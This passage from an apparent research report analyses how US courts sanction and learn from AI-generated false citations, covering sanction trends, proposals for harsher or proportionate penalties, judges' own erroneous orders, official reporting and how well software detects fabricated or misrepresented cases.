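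The growing share of self-represented litigants explains only part of the decline. Judges rarely fine them heavily and cannot refer them for discipline, so a rise in their share would lower both rates, but it rose by only two percentage points. Even if every fine in 2025 had fallen on a lawyer, that shift would have lowered the overall rate only from 18.5% to 17.9%. Self-represented litigants could account for more of the decline if judges also became more lenient towards them, for example by giving a standard warning once the problem had become familiar. The rest may reflect similar leniency towards lawyers, or the tracker may now be finding more of the minor decisions.

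Meanwhile, the largest awards have been growing. In one of the four federal cases in the UIC count, the Sixth Circuit appeals court imposed more than $30,000 in fees, plus $15,000 in punitive sanctions on each lawyer. In December 2025 a state trial court in Chicago ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 and his firm to pay $49,500 after a brief for the city's housing authority misrepresented the law 14 times. But sanctions have also become less certain, and the calculation for Ward suggests that larger awards do not make up for this.

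### The decline in 2026

Charlotin's counts then began to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. These figures must be worldwide. The first three quarters total 1,273, close to the 1,264 worldwide cases that *Commit or Abstain?* gives for 2026. The database held 1,492 US cases in mid-October, and subtracting Langham's totals for earlier years leaves at most about 920 for 2026.

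Neither the rise nor the fall shows directly what sanctions have done. The number of recorded errors, *R*, is roughly a product:

*R* = *N* × *h* × *u* × *p* × *w*

Sanctions are meant to reduce the share of AI-drafted filings that people file without checking. The number of recorded errors also depends on how many filings people draft with AI, and on the share of caught errors that a judge writes about and a tracker lists. If the number of AI-drafted filings quadrupled, sanctions halved the unchecked share, and nothing else changed, recorded errors would still double and the sanctions would look like a failure.

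*N* has certainly grown. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI at work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports a summer 2026 survey in which 96% of law students with summer jobs at firms had used AI there, up from 80% a year earlier. Whatever caused the decline in 2026 must therefore have outweighed the growth in use.

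**Better models.** Charlotin largely credits improved models and tools, and told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue". The evidence on models is mixed. The ChatGPT versions that Liu and colleagues tested did not improve steadily, and GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version from mid-2024. Newer models do seem to abstain more often when they have no answer. *Commit or Abstain?* adapted a test in which a model identifies the ruling that a judge cited a case for, replacing the right answer in 1,670 questions with "none of these". GPT-4o-mini, an older model, chose a wrong ruling 86% of the time, compared with 38% for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model that abstains more often should invent fewer cases, although this test measures a different mistake.

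Citation-checking software is now cheap or free. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, offers free tools for comparing AI's legal work with real court records, and Charlotin has built his own checker. In the *Commit or Abstain?* experiments, accepting Gemini's answer only when a second, much cheaper model agreed cut wrong citations by half. Recorded errors fall when filers use such tools but rise when opponents or judges use them, because *p* increases, so the tools could raise or lower the total.

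Judges may be writing about fewer of the invented cases they see. An invented case was news in 2023, but a busy judge may now ignore one. That would lower *w*, and the count would fall even if filings had not improved. The falling rate of fines fits this explanation, since judges who stop imposing fines may soon stop mentioning the errors at all. Errors that judges cannot easily spot would also lower the count.

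Charlotin is still adding decisions from recent quarters. The third-quarter figure would need to grow by 23% to match the first-quarter figure, and his count for earlier years has grown by more than that since December 2025. The fourth-quarter figure would need to more than double. The growth of the whole database is a better check, because it does not depend on the dates of the decisions. The database grew by about five cases a day between 17 May, when it held 1,455, and 10 October, when it held 2,184, and then by about 3.4 a day until 23 November. Some of the slowdown therefore looks real, unless Charlotin has been spending less time searching.

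If fear of sanctions were doing much to reduce errors, lawyers' errors should be falling faster than those of self-represented litigants, since lawyers have far more to lose. But lawyers' share of the US cases has barely changed. They accounted for 40% of cases in 2025, 38% in 2026 up to 27 July, and about 41% of the 252 cases added to Charlotin's US list between then and mid-October. This is a crude test, and it would miss a real effect if lawyers' use of AI had grown faster than other people's. Still, explanations that apply to everyone, such as better models and late entries, fit the figures better than sanctions do.

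### The case for harsher penalties

By late 2025, some judges had decided that sanctions were not deterring false filings. The district judge in *HoosierVac*, the Indiana case with three false briefs, wrote that earlier penalties "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent". A federal judge in Washington State said much the same in November 2025.

The strongest response came in *Johnson v. Dunn*, the federal case in Alabama in which Matthew Reeves added five false citations from ChatGPT to two motions. Judge Anna Manasco imposed the same reprimand, removal and referral on Reeves, the colleague who had drafted and signed the motions, and the head of their practice group. She also ordered each of them to give a copy of her decision to every client, colleague, opposing lawyer and judge in their current cases. She acknowledged that these sanctions went beyond the penalties in earlier AI cases,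 and held that "no lesser sanction" would deter such conduct.

Manasco could not use Rule 11, because it does not cover discovery motions, which concern the exchange of evidence before trial. She relied on the court's inherent power instead, so she had to find conduct "tantamount to bad faith". In 2024 Jessica Gunder had listed the discovery exception as one of three reasons why Rule 11 was inadequate for generative AI, along with the 21-day safe harbour and the obstacles to sanctions that a judge starts without a request. Judges had nevertheless used the rule against lawyers more than forty times by late 2025, according to Rodriguez's list.

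Rodriguez would repair the rule by amending it. Besides ending the bad-faith test for proceedings that judges start, he proposes three changes:

- The safe harbour would no longer cover papers that cite nonexistent authorities. A party could ask for sanctions at once, with a sworn statement of its efforts to find the cases. Withdrawing the paper would not block a sanction, but the judge could take the withdrawal into account.
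- Judges could order the filer to pay the other side's fees without waiting for a motion.
- A sanction would have to be "tailored" to deterrence, where the present rule says "limited".

He also wants official guidance saying that lawyers must confirm that each authority exists and supports the point it is cited for, and that they cannot delegate this duty to a person or a machine.

These proposals correspond to the three parts of his theory. An objective test makes punishment more certain, ending the 21-day safe-harbour wait makes it quicker, and fee awards make it more severe. Fee awards may increase certainty the most, since they would pay the opponent to look for fabrications. Ending the wait is more doubtful. At present, a warning from the landlord's lawyer gives Ward a strong reason to correct the brief before the judge relies on it. Under Rodriguez's rule she would have less to gain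 from a prompt correction, though the judge could still give her some credit for it.

His claim that sanctions do not deter is weaker than his remedies. He infers it from the growing number of cases, but his own survey figures show that AI use was spreading fast at the same time. Nobody knows how many false citations there would have been without *Mata* and the fines that followed.

### The case for proportion

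Ralph Artigliere, a retired judge, and William Hamilton, a law professor, think *Johnson* went too far. In *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025), they point out that the motions were routine and stated the law correctly apart from the citations, and that the other side lost only the time it spent exposing the errors. Two of the three lawyers did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. All three admitted the errors, and their firm paid for a review of 2,400 citations in 330 filings that found no other fabrications.

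Two similar cases from the same spring and summer ended in sanctions. In *In re Martin*, a bankruptcy lawyer who had withdrawn a brief with invented authorities paid $5,500 and had to attend training with a senior partner. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a large team of lawyers corrected two false citations when Michael Wilner, the retired magistrate judge presiding, asked about them, but left others in place. Wilner ordered their firms to pay about $31,000 and did not name the individual lawyers. Yet he also wrote that strong deterrence was needed, so he evidently thought that making the firms pay would provide it.

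Artigliere and Hamilton propose that judges rate four things as high, medium or low: the harm, each lawyer's culpability, how fully the lawyer corrected the error, and the need for deterrence. Low ratings would lead to a corrected filing, fees or training, and suspension would require several high ratings. They worry that career-ending penalties will discourage lawyers from using helpful technology. They also note that judges who withdraw their own erroneous orders do not usually face accusations of bad faith.

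Their best argument is that treating the two lawyers who had not used ChatGPT like Reeves blurs the difference between ignoring a firm's rules and trusting a partner's edits. Manasco's approach has some merit even there, because a senior lawyer who may have to answer for a colleague's citations has a reason to check them, which raises the chance of catching an error before filing. Her order to distribute the decision also works by damaging reputations, the largest loss in Ward's calculation.

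Neither side has evidence that settles whether a lesser sanction would have been enough. In March 2026 the same Alabama court suspended another lawyer for three months over fabricated citations and ordered him and his firm to pay more than $47,000 in fees. He may have filed some of the citations before *Johnson*. If he filed them afterwards, the harshest order in the country did not deter a lawyer practicing in the same court.

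### People who do it again

Repeat offenders look like the clearest evidence that sanctions fail. The lawyer in *ByoPlanet* filed hallucinated material in four related federal cases in Florida and had to pay $85,567.75 in fees. Melendez (2026) reports in *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* that in April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised to stop citing invented cases and then cited more. Two months later, Masnick (2026) reported that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an advocacy group, had replaced a brief containing fake cases with a "corrected" one that contained more.

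In the Delaware state case *Leiske v. Kidd*, a lawyer's correction failed without any new fabrication. He learned that the quotations in his brief did not exist, removed the quotation marks, and left the false descriptions of the cases in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm.

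Most of these people, as well as Douglass in New York and Guo in Ohio, repeated the error after a warning or an accusation but before any court had penalised them. Their conduct is evidence that being caught does not always change behaviour, but it does not show whether a fine does. To find out, a researcher would have to follow lawyers after their first sanction. The researcher could compare lawyers whose cases were randomly assigned to two judges in the same court, one of whom fines more readily. Comparing fined lawyers with warned ones would be less fair, because judges fine the worst offenders, who may be the most likely to offend again whatever the court does.

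### What a comparison between states would need

States are adopting rules at different times, while new AI models reach every state at once, so researchers have a way to separate the effect of a rule from that of better models. New York and Florida changed their rules in June 2026, and California follows in January 2027.

The basic method is to compare changes. Let *F*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub> be the share of Florida briefs with a fabricated citation before and after the rule, and let *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> be the same shares in states without one. The estimated effect is

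(*F*<sub>2</sub> − *F*<sub>1</sub>) − (*C*<sub>2</sub> − *C*<sub>1</sub>)

If Florida's share fell from 4% to 2% while the other states' fell from 4% to 3%, one percentage point of Florida's drop would be attributed to the rule and the other to whatever improved briefs everywhere.

Researchers cannot get these shares from trackers. A new rule draws attention to false citations, so Florida's judges might mention them more often, and the recorded number could rise while the true number fell. Researchers would need random samples of briefs, checked the same way in every state and period. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one-point effect, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, they would need about 9,800 briefs in each of the four groups.

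A comparison of Florida with other states would also need data from several periods before June 2026, to show that their trends were similar. Florida's Supreme Court acted when false citations were already worrying the state's lower courts. If a state adopts a rule just after an unusually bad spell, its numbers may improve even if the rule does nothing.

New York's reminder and Florida's stricter certification are different treatments, so an average of their effects would not be very informative. California's new duties apply only to lawyers, which allows a second comparison within the state. If the law works, lawyers' briefs should improve more than those of self-represented litigants.

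None of these rules sets the size of a fine, so the best test of whether fines deter may be Oregon's schedule of fines. Researchers could compare the briefs that Oregon's Court of Appeals received before and after December 2025 with those filed in appeal courts elsewhere. They would also have to ask Oregon's lawyers whether they knew the fine for citing a fabricated case, because the schedule could not deter lawyers who had never heard of it.

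## Whether courts are learning from AI errors

A court can punish an AI error without learning from it. Institutional learning is a lasting change in an institution's rules or practice that results from earlier errors and spreads beyond the people who first encountered them. A judge who fines Ward for citing *Pell* has only responded to one brief. If the judge's colleagues, or judges in the next county, then start checking citations before they rule, courts have learned something.

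Outsiders cannot see what judges have understood, but they can look for five signs:

- A court or legislature adopts a rule because of an error.
- It does so without a long delay.
- Later courts cite the earlier decisions.
- Similar cases within a state end more and more alike.
- The same failure happens less often.

### New rules and how long they took

Individual judges made the fastest rules. Gabriel Fuentes, the magistrate judge in Chicago, issued his disclosure order in June 2023, the same month Judge Castel penalised the lawyers in *Mata*. Statewide rules took much longer. Florida's Supreme Court acted in May 2026, almost three years after *Mata* and more than a year after one of the state's appeal courts dismissed a self-represented man's appeals.

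California's governor signed Senate Bill 574 about a year after *Noland*, and the bill's wording suggests that the decision influenced it. The *Noland* judges wrote that no court paper should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer "has not personally read and verified", and the bill used almost the same phrase until legislators deleted "read".

A quick response is not always a good sign. Florida's trial circuits acted before the state Supreme Court did, and their local orders differed so much that the Supreme Court replaced them all. When it wrote its own rule, the court had the benefit of the circuits' experience.

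### What became of *Mata* and its fake case

By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times according to Lexis and 265 times according to Westlaw, UNC Law Library reports. Each figure is about a third of the number of decisions that carried the same service's warning about false authorities, so at least two-thirds of those decisions do not cite *Mata*, the best-known precedent. The judges may know the case and still not cite it, because it comes from a federal trial court and does not bind other courts, and by 2026 most judges had a more local example.

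Castel attached a copy of *Varghese*, the invented decision, to his order and stamped it with a warning not to cite it. The only other court to cite it is the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which used it in a 2026 disciplinary case to illustrate the danger of invented cases.

Lexis and Westlaw helped contain it and have kept improving their methods since. Both have sometimes linked an invented citation to the real case printed at the same volume and page. Lexis designed its newest warning to prevent this, and plans to tell readers whether a flagged item is an invented citation, an invented name on a real citation, a false quotation or a false holding. Westlaw has added "Use of artificial intelligence" to its index of legal topics. By June its editors had filed 54 case summaries under the new entry, so a judge in any state can look up how other judges handled the problem.

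The two publishers have learned from AI errors more clearly than any other institution involved. They corrected the *Varghese* text within days, made the correction routine and kept refining it. But their task was easier than the courts', because one company can change every copy of a decision at once.

### How an invented case gets into a court order

Judges commonly ask one side's lawyer to draft a ruling for them to sign, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) explains. If the tenant won and the judge asked Ward to draft the order, the signed order could cite *Pell*.

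Something similar happened in *Campos and Munoz*, the San Diego dispute over a dog. The full opinion, reproduced in the State Bar of California's seminar materials *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, traces one of the two invented cases, *Marriage of Twigg*, to a Reddit article by a blogger who writes about divorce. A friend sent the article to Leslie Munoz, who had the dog. She cited *Twigg* in a declaration, and her former partner's lawyer copied it into the proposed order.

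When the former partner's side finally told the appeal court that *Twigg* did not exist, Munoz's lawyer, Roxanne Bonar, insisted that it did and supplied a decision date and two more citations for it, all false. She later conceded that AI tools might have been the source, and said she had assumed that citations in the court's official record "had already been vetted". Readers reasonably suppose that a judge has checked the citations in a signed order, whereas a brief presents only one side's argument.

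The judges urged the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, to consider rules on verifying citations, particularly in orders that the parties draft. Eight days later they added a note explaining why the existing standard for judges did not solve the problem. On its face, the standard seems to apply only when judges or their own staff use generative AI, but the commissioner who approved this order had relied on a lawyer's draft.

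### Whether outcomes in California are converging

California's appeal judges now explain their penalties by comparing them with those in earlier AI cases. In *Campos and Munoz*, the judges started from the penalties of $1,500 in *Alvarez* and $1,750 in *Schlichter*. They found Bonar's conduct much more serious because she had defended *Twigg* after the other side exposed it and still had not explained the extra citations. They ordered her to pay $5,000 and reported her to the State Bar.

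Bonar's $5,000 fine comes to $2,500 for each of the two invented cases, five times the rate in *Alvarez*. The judges' reasoning has changed since the four fines of late 2025, when the number of errors mattered more than the lawyer's honesty, but the amounts have not become more alike. The judges also compared Bonar's fine with only the two smallest fines. They cited *Noland* and *Shayan* on other points but did not mention the penalties in those cases, $10,000 and $7,500, which make $5,000 look lenient.

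### Georgia's two orders

The hardest test of whether courts are learning is whether judges stop making AI errors themselves. *Shahid v. Esaam*, decided by the Court of Appeals of Georgia on 30 June 2025, seems to be the first case in which a Georgia appeal court met this problem. Nimat Shahid had asked a trial judge to reopen her divorce because her husband had notified her of it only by a published notice after she moved to Texas. The judge refused in an order that relied on two invented cases. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited both, and the order named her as its drafter.

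The hearing had no transcript, and without one a Georgia appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The appeal judges held that two invented cases in the order were enough to defeat that presumption, so they set the order aside and required a new hearing. They made no finding about who had put the cases there. Of the 15 citations in Lynch's appeal brief, seven were to invented cases and four were to real cases about something else. The judges ordered her to pay Shahid $2,500, the most their rule allowed.

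In *Shahid*, the Georgia judges borrowed a list of the harms that fake opinions cause from *Mata*, a New York case. One of those harms is that a losing party may defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity. In March 2026 the San Diego appeal judges cited *Shahid* when they held that a judge who relies on invented cases abuses the court's discretion. Twelve weeks later, appeal judges reviewing a Fresno case relied on the San Diego decision. These citations are the best evidence that courts can learn about AI errors from courts in other states.

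The best evidence that courts are not learning comes from Georgia itself. On 12 September 2025, ten weeks after *Shahid*, a trial judge in Clayton County signed an order refusing a new trial to Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder. A prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, had largely written the order with AI software and had not checked its citations. The state's highest court later listed nine citations in the order that were invented or did not support the point made.

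Leslie said in March 2026 that her draft had been revised and that she did not believe it had contained the false cases. Law&Crime compared her 37-page draft with the 33-page order the judge signed and found the same number of citations in both. Whoever shortened the draft apparently did not notice that some of the cases did not exist.

In *Payne v. State* (2026), the Supreme Court of Georgia suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months, required 12 extra hours of training and admonished her office. It set aside the trial judge's order and told the judge to produce a new one without a draft from either side's lawyers. It also "strongly encourage[d]" other trial judges to review proposed orders carefully. The court did not cite *Shahid*. It had no duty to cite a lower court, and the justices may well have known the case, but they missed a chance to tell trial judges that this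 had already happened once.

Leslie's office reacted faster than the courts. Nine days after the hearing, the district attorney apologised by letter and promised to add AI to the office's policies, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that she has since done so. Two justices thought this response made the admonishment of the office unnecessary. Her promise implies that the office had no specific AI policy almost three years after *Mata*.

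### A warning that a judge ignored

In the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a mother in Fresno County sought a protective order for her son against his father. In the closing brief, the father's lawyer cited a nonexistent case and claimed that abuse requires a reasonable fear of imminent serious injury, although the statute lists that as only one of four alternatives. The mother's lawyer told the judge about both mistakes.

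The judge ruled for the father in December 2024 and copied the faulty passages almost word for word. She changed the mother's name to "Mother" but kept a missing space after a section sign, so the appeal judges thought she might have pasted the text. In May 2026 they reversed the ruling and sent the case to a different trial judge. Charlotin lists the case as an error by both a lawyer and a judge.

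The Fresno judge ruled before *Shahid* and *Noland*, so she did not ignore either decision. *Payne* is the only one of these state cases in which the trial judge signed the order after an appeal court in the same state had dealt with the same failure, and one repeat is too few to show a trend. Other judges will also learn less from the Fresno ruling than they could, because the appeal court did not certify it for publication and California's rules generally forbid courts and lawyers to cite such opinions.

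### Federal judges and their staff

Two federal trial judges withdrew faulty orders in the summer of 2025. Julien Neals in New Jersey had refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit in an opinion that contained nonexistent quotations. Henry Wingate in Mississippi had issued a temporary restraining order that mentioned parties and allegations from outside the case. The Washington Times (2025) reported in August that neither had explained what happened.

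Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, demanded an explanation. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, and Wingate wrote that his law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool, to help with drafting. Wingate said the draft should not have been filed.

Other chambers run the same risk. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, though only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use among both the judges and the people working with them.

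Because 390 judges did not reply, the share of the sample that had used AI could be anywhere from 14%, if none of them had, to 91%, if all of them had. Judges who find AI interesting may have been more willing to answer, and those embarrassed about using it less willing. The survey also provides no direct evidence about state judges.

It also reports that 45.5% of the judges said court administrators had not offered them AI training, and another 15.7% were not sure. Three in four of those offered training attended, so the problem seems to be too little training being offered rather than unwilling judges. About one in four judges had no official AI policy for their chambers. In the same month, every California court that had not banned generative AI had to have a policy in place. On this measure California was ahead of the federal courts, although its policies did not cover the copied drafts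 that caused trouble in San Diego.

### What happens to the judge

The lawyers and judges in these cases contributed to the same false orders but faced different consequences.

| Case | Lawyer | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| *Shahid*, Georgia | $2,500 penalty | Order set aside; no finding on fault |
| *Campos and Munoz*, California | $5,000 penalty; report to State Bar | Appeal court found error; order stands |
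| *H. C. v. Contreras*, California | No penalty | Ruling reversed; case moved to another judge |
| *Payne*, Georgia | Six-month suspension from the state's highest court; training | Order set aside; new one required |
| Neals and Wingate, federal | None involved | Withdrew their own orders |

No judge in the table paid a fine or lost the right to hear cases. The commissioner who approved the San Diego order is now a Superior Court judge, according to the Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026). Law professors told Law360 that neither Neals nor Wingate was likely to face discipline (*Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*). The Georgia justices left open the question of discipline, noting that their decision did not affect any proceedings before the state's Judicial Qualifications Commission, which handles complaints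 about judges.

Some of this difference is justified. Appeals exist to correct judges' mistakes, and a judge who feared personal punishment for a wrong ruling would find it harder to decide freely. Also, the false citations in the state cases came from lawyers, who owe courts a duty of honesty.

But courts do not excuse lawyers for trusting someone else's text. In *Shayan*, Fahim Farivar blamed his staff and still paid $7,500. The San Diego judges wrote that courts and parties alike must verify the citations in every order, though they don't face the same penalties. Appeals are also an imperfect remedy. The wronged party has to notice the error and pay for the appeal, and the order in the dog case survived. One expert told The Washington Times that such errors "aren't just simple mistakes that can be fixed on appeal".

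Leniency could help courts learn if judges responded by being open about what went wrong. Aviation partly works this way, giving pilots who report their own mistakes some protection from penalties. Judges have so far been treated leniently but have said little about their mistakes. None of the state appeal opinions records an explanation from the trial judge, and the two federal judges explained themselves only after a senator pressed them.

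Some New York legislators prefer penalties. The Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (November 2026) reported on a bill that would discipline judges who recklessly use AI in their decisions. If the bill covers only a judge's own use of AI, it would not apply to cases like those in Georgia and California, where the judges signed or copied what lawyers had written.

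### Failure to learn, or useful experiment?

Critics can turn the differences between courts into an argument that courts have not learned:

1. Since *Mata*, judges have had good reason to know that AI systems invent cases.
2. Courts that learn from a shared problem come to treat similar cases alike.
3. Courts still treat similar cases differently.
4. So courts have not learned.

Few people would now dispute that judges have had fair warning about AI errors. The claim that learning makes courts alike is much weaker across the whole country than within a single state, where judges work under one set of rules. Courts in Ohio and Florida have different powers, and each could study its own cases carefully and settle on a different answer. Unexplained differences between judges probably do exist, as the split between two judges over the same lawyer in *HoosierVac* suggests, but nobody has measured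 how large they are in any state. The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that judges under the same rules have not yet learned much from one another.

Defenders of variety can reply that the states are running an experiment. The idea goes back at least to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in a 1932 dissent that a single state may serve as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Applied to AI errors, the argument runs as follows:

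1. Nobody knows which response to AI errors works best.
2. If states try different responses, a bad one does limited damage and the results show which ones work.
3. Other states can then copy the successful ones.
4. So the differences are useful, at least for now.

No one has shown that fines, certificates or disclosure rules reduce false citations. The rules differ enough to be informative, though, and comparing briefs from Florida and California could settle much of the argument about disclosure.

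Courts cannot yet tell which responses to AI errors work, because they have mostly compared the responses and not their results. Oregon's judges looked at other states' fines before writing their own schedule, but they had no way to find out whether lawyers in those states had cited fewer invented cases afterwards. Georgia's ruling in *Shahid* spread to California because its reasoning was persuasive, but nobody had checked whether Georgia's trial judges had become more careful, and *Payne* suggests that at least one had not.

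Differences between two judges in the same courthouse also cannot be justified as an experiment, because the judges are not testing rival policies and the people they penalise are treated unequally.

The main record of how courts respond currently depends on Charlotin's willingness to keep updating it. He told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that he was adding five or six cases a day, up from two or three in September, and that it was "starting to feel a bit too much".

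### A proposal for official reporting

In *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (Bloomberg Government, February 2026), Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who teaches at Washington University in St. Louis and runs an AI company, asks Congress to make the Administrative Office of the US Courts publish figures on AI-related sanctions and fee awards. The office already has to publish yearly statistics on sanctions against debtors' lawyers in bankruptcy cases. Roberts would extend 28 U.S.C. § 476, the law that governs the office's other public reports, to cover the AI figures. The change would not regulate the use of AI or require any judge to impose a sanction.

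He argues that the bankruptcy figures have not interfered with judges' independence or discouraged legitimate arguments. Without similar data on AI errors, he says, nobody can tell where the errors cluster, whether standing orders deter them, or whether larger fines work better than referrals to the bar. Official figures would show where errors cluster because they would not depend on who happens to report cases to a tracker.

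Totals alone would not settle the questions about deterrence, because sanctions could fall for reasons other than lawyers becoming more careful. They would also leave out the facts needed to compare cases, such as the number of false citations and whether the lawyer admitted them.

Counting only sanctions and fees would also leave out most cases. By Vaquill's figures, fewer than half of the US entries on lawyers in Charlotin's database record a professional sanction or a payment. The proposal would not count warnings, so its figures could not show what share of errors judges punish.

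Roberts's plan covers only federal courts. The states could do the same through their own court administrators, who already send caseload figures to the National Center for State Courts. A useful form could be short, recording the kind and number of false authorities, whether a lawyer, a self-represented litigant or a judge was responsible, how the error was discovered, whether the person admitted it, and what the court did. It would have to cover every false authority that a judge identifies, including those in the court's own orders. If clerks had to complete it only when a judge imposed a sanction, a busy judge could avoid the paperwork by not sanctioning the lawyer.

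## What the record shows about readiness for more capable AI

Even complete official figures would cover only the errors that judges find. As AI systems improve, people will probably use them to write more of what they file, and the remaining mistakes may be rarer in each document, harder to spot or more numerous overall. Readiness is the ability to notice such errors, establish who is responsible, correct them and prevent more. A court can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it might always establish who was responsible for a false brief when the other side complains, but still rely on dozens of false briefs that nobody complained about.

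### From invented cases to false accounts of real ones

In February 2026, Chief Judge Elrod of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit wrote that AI errors now often appear as "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases", which are harder to recognise than invented cases (*Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, 2026).

A trial judge ordered a law firm to pay its opponents' fees for suing without a proper investigation. Heather Hersh, a lawyer at the firm, filed a reply brief in the appeal. The appeal judges listed 16 fabricated quotations in it and five other serious misrepresentations. The cases she cited were real, but she described *Lewis v. Brown & Root*, for instance, as a decision that had reversed sanctions, when it had upheld them.

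Hersh first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges checked the case summaries on three free websites, found none of the false quotations, and concluded that she had used AI to draft most or all of the brief. They fined her $2,500, or about $119 for each error. Oregon's schedule sets a fine of $1,000 for each made-up quotation, so her 16 made-up quotations would have led to a $16,000 fine there before any cap.

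Elrod gave no figures for the change. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database involve a real authority cited for something it does not support. Most of those probably involve a fabrication as well, since only one of the 50 entries from late May 2026 recorded a misrepresentation alone. Briefs like Hersh's, in which every case exists, seem newer. The database cannot show how fast their number is growing, because they seldom arouse suspicion.

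One reason to expect the change is that a filer who looks up each case before filing will remove the invented ones but leave the false descriptions in place. Charlotin's own explanation, as quoted by OPB, is that AI is "just too good — but not perfect".

Some errors do not involve case law. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026), by two litigators, describes a breach-of-contract suit against their client that quoted provisions the contract did not contain. In another case, their opponent cited authorities copied from their own earlier briefs and claimed the opposite conclusion. The litigators inferred the use of AI from the text and were writing about their opponents, so these are anecdotes. But the false contract terms resemble the invented witnesses in New Mexico's *Sandoval* case, because catching either error required comparing the filing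 with the evidence.

### Why a lookup is not enough

A case citation works like an address. "711 F.2d 1287" means page 1287 of volume 711 in a particular series of law reports. A reader with no legal training can check whether a case exists by entering the citation in a database and comparing the name that comes up with the one cited. Liu and colleagues give the example of "*In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348". The address is real, but the case there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

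Hersh's claim about *Lewis* would pass the same check, because the citation leads to a decision with the right name, on the right area of law. The error is in how she describes what the judges decided, and a database index does not record whether a description is accurate. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that Westlaw's KeyCite service does not help either. KeyCite shows whether later courts have undermined a decision, and a lawyer's misdescription does not affect that.

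False quotations are easier to catch, because a reader can search the decision for the quoted words. But a lawyer can defeat that check by deleting the quotation marks, as happened in the Delaware case *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026). The judge noted that the corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti*, for the idea that fiduciaries almost always have financial stakes aligned with the organisations they serve. *Perconti* is about the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and does not contain that idea.

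Hicks matches several kinds of AI mistake with the checks that catch them. The table below adds false quotations to these mistakes and shows who has a reason to check for each one.

| Error | What catches it | Who has a reason to look |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated case | Looking up the citation | Opponent, judge |
| False quotation | Searching the decision's text | Opponent, judge |
| Misrepresented case | Reading the decision | Opponent, judge |
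| Real case that a later court has overturned | A citator, which tracks later rulings | Opponent, judge |
| Needless concession or dropped argument | A lawyer who knows the case | The filer's own side |

The last row comes from Hicks's summary of tests by Harvey, a legal AI company. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to concede, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. The opponent benefits from such a mistake, so will not report it. A judge who sees it will usually take it for the lawyer's decision.

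### How well software finds the errors

The error rate of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools is now old, and the 2026 studies measure different things. Liu and colleagues compared how often different generations of ChatGPT invented citations. They checked more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener and Westlaw, and counted one as false if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reporter citation. About 25% were false for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

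If citation errors were independent, a draft with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Ordinary drafts may contain fewer, because the researchers modelled their prompts on filings that contained errors. However, they did not count misrepresented cases.

Their second experiment tested whether software can catch errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs written before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements that older language models had written about what a case had decided, and checked each by hand. Then they asked AI systems to pick out the false passages in 390 of these texts. The systems could search CourtListener and the web and read decisions.

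| Error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| Name and address belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| False quotation | 95% | 72% |
| Misrepresented case | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 4% |

GPT-5 found 84% of the errors with these search tools and 58% without them. However, only 41% of the passages it flagged were false. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of the passages it flagged were false. The misrepresentations were partly artificial, and real ones may be harder or easier for software to catch.

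Precision matters more as errors become rarer. About a quarter of the citations in the whole set were false, 1,107 against 3,392 correct ones. If *r* is the share of errors a system finds and *P* the share of its flags that are right, the share of correct citations that it wrongly flags is roughly

*f* = *r* × (1 − *P*) / *P* × 1,107 / 3,392

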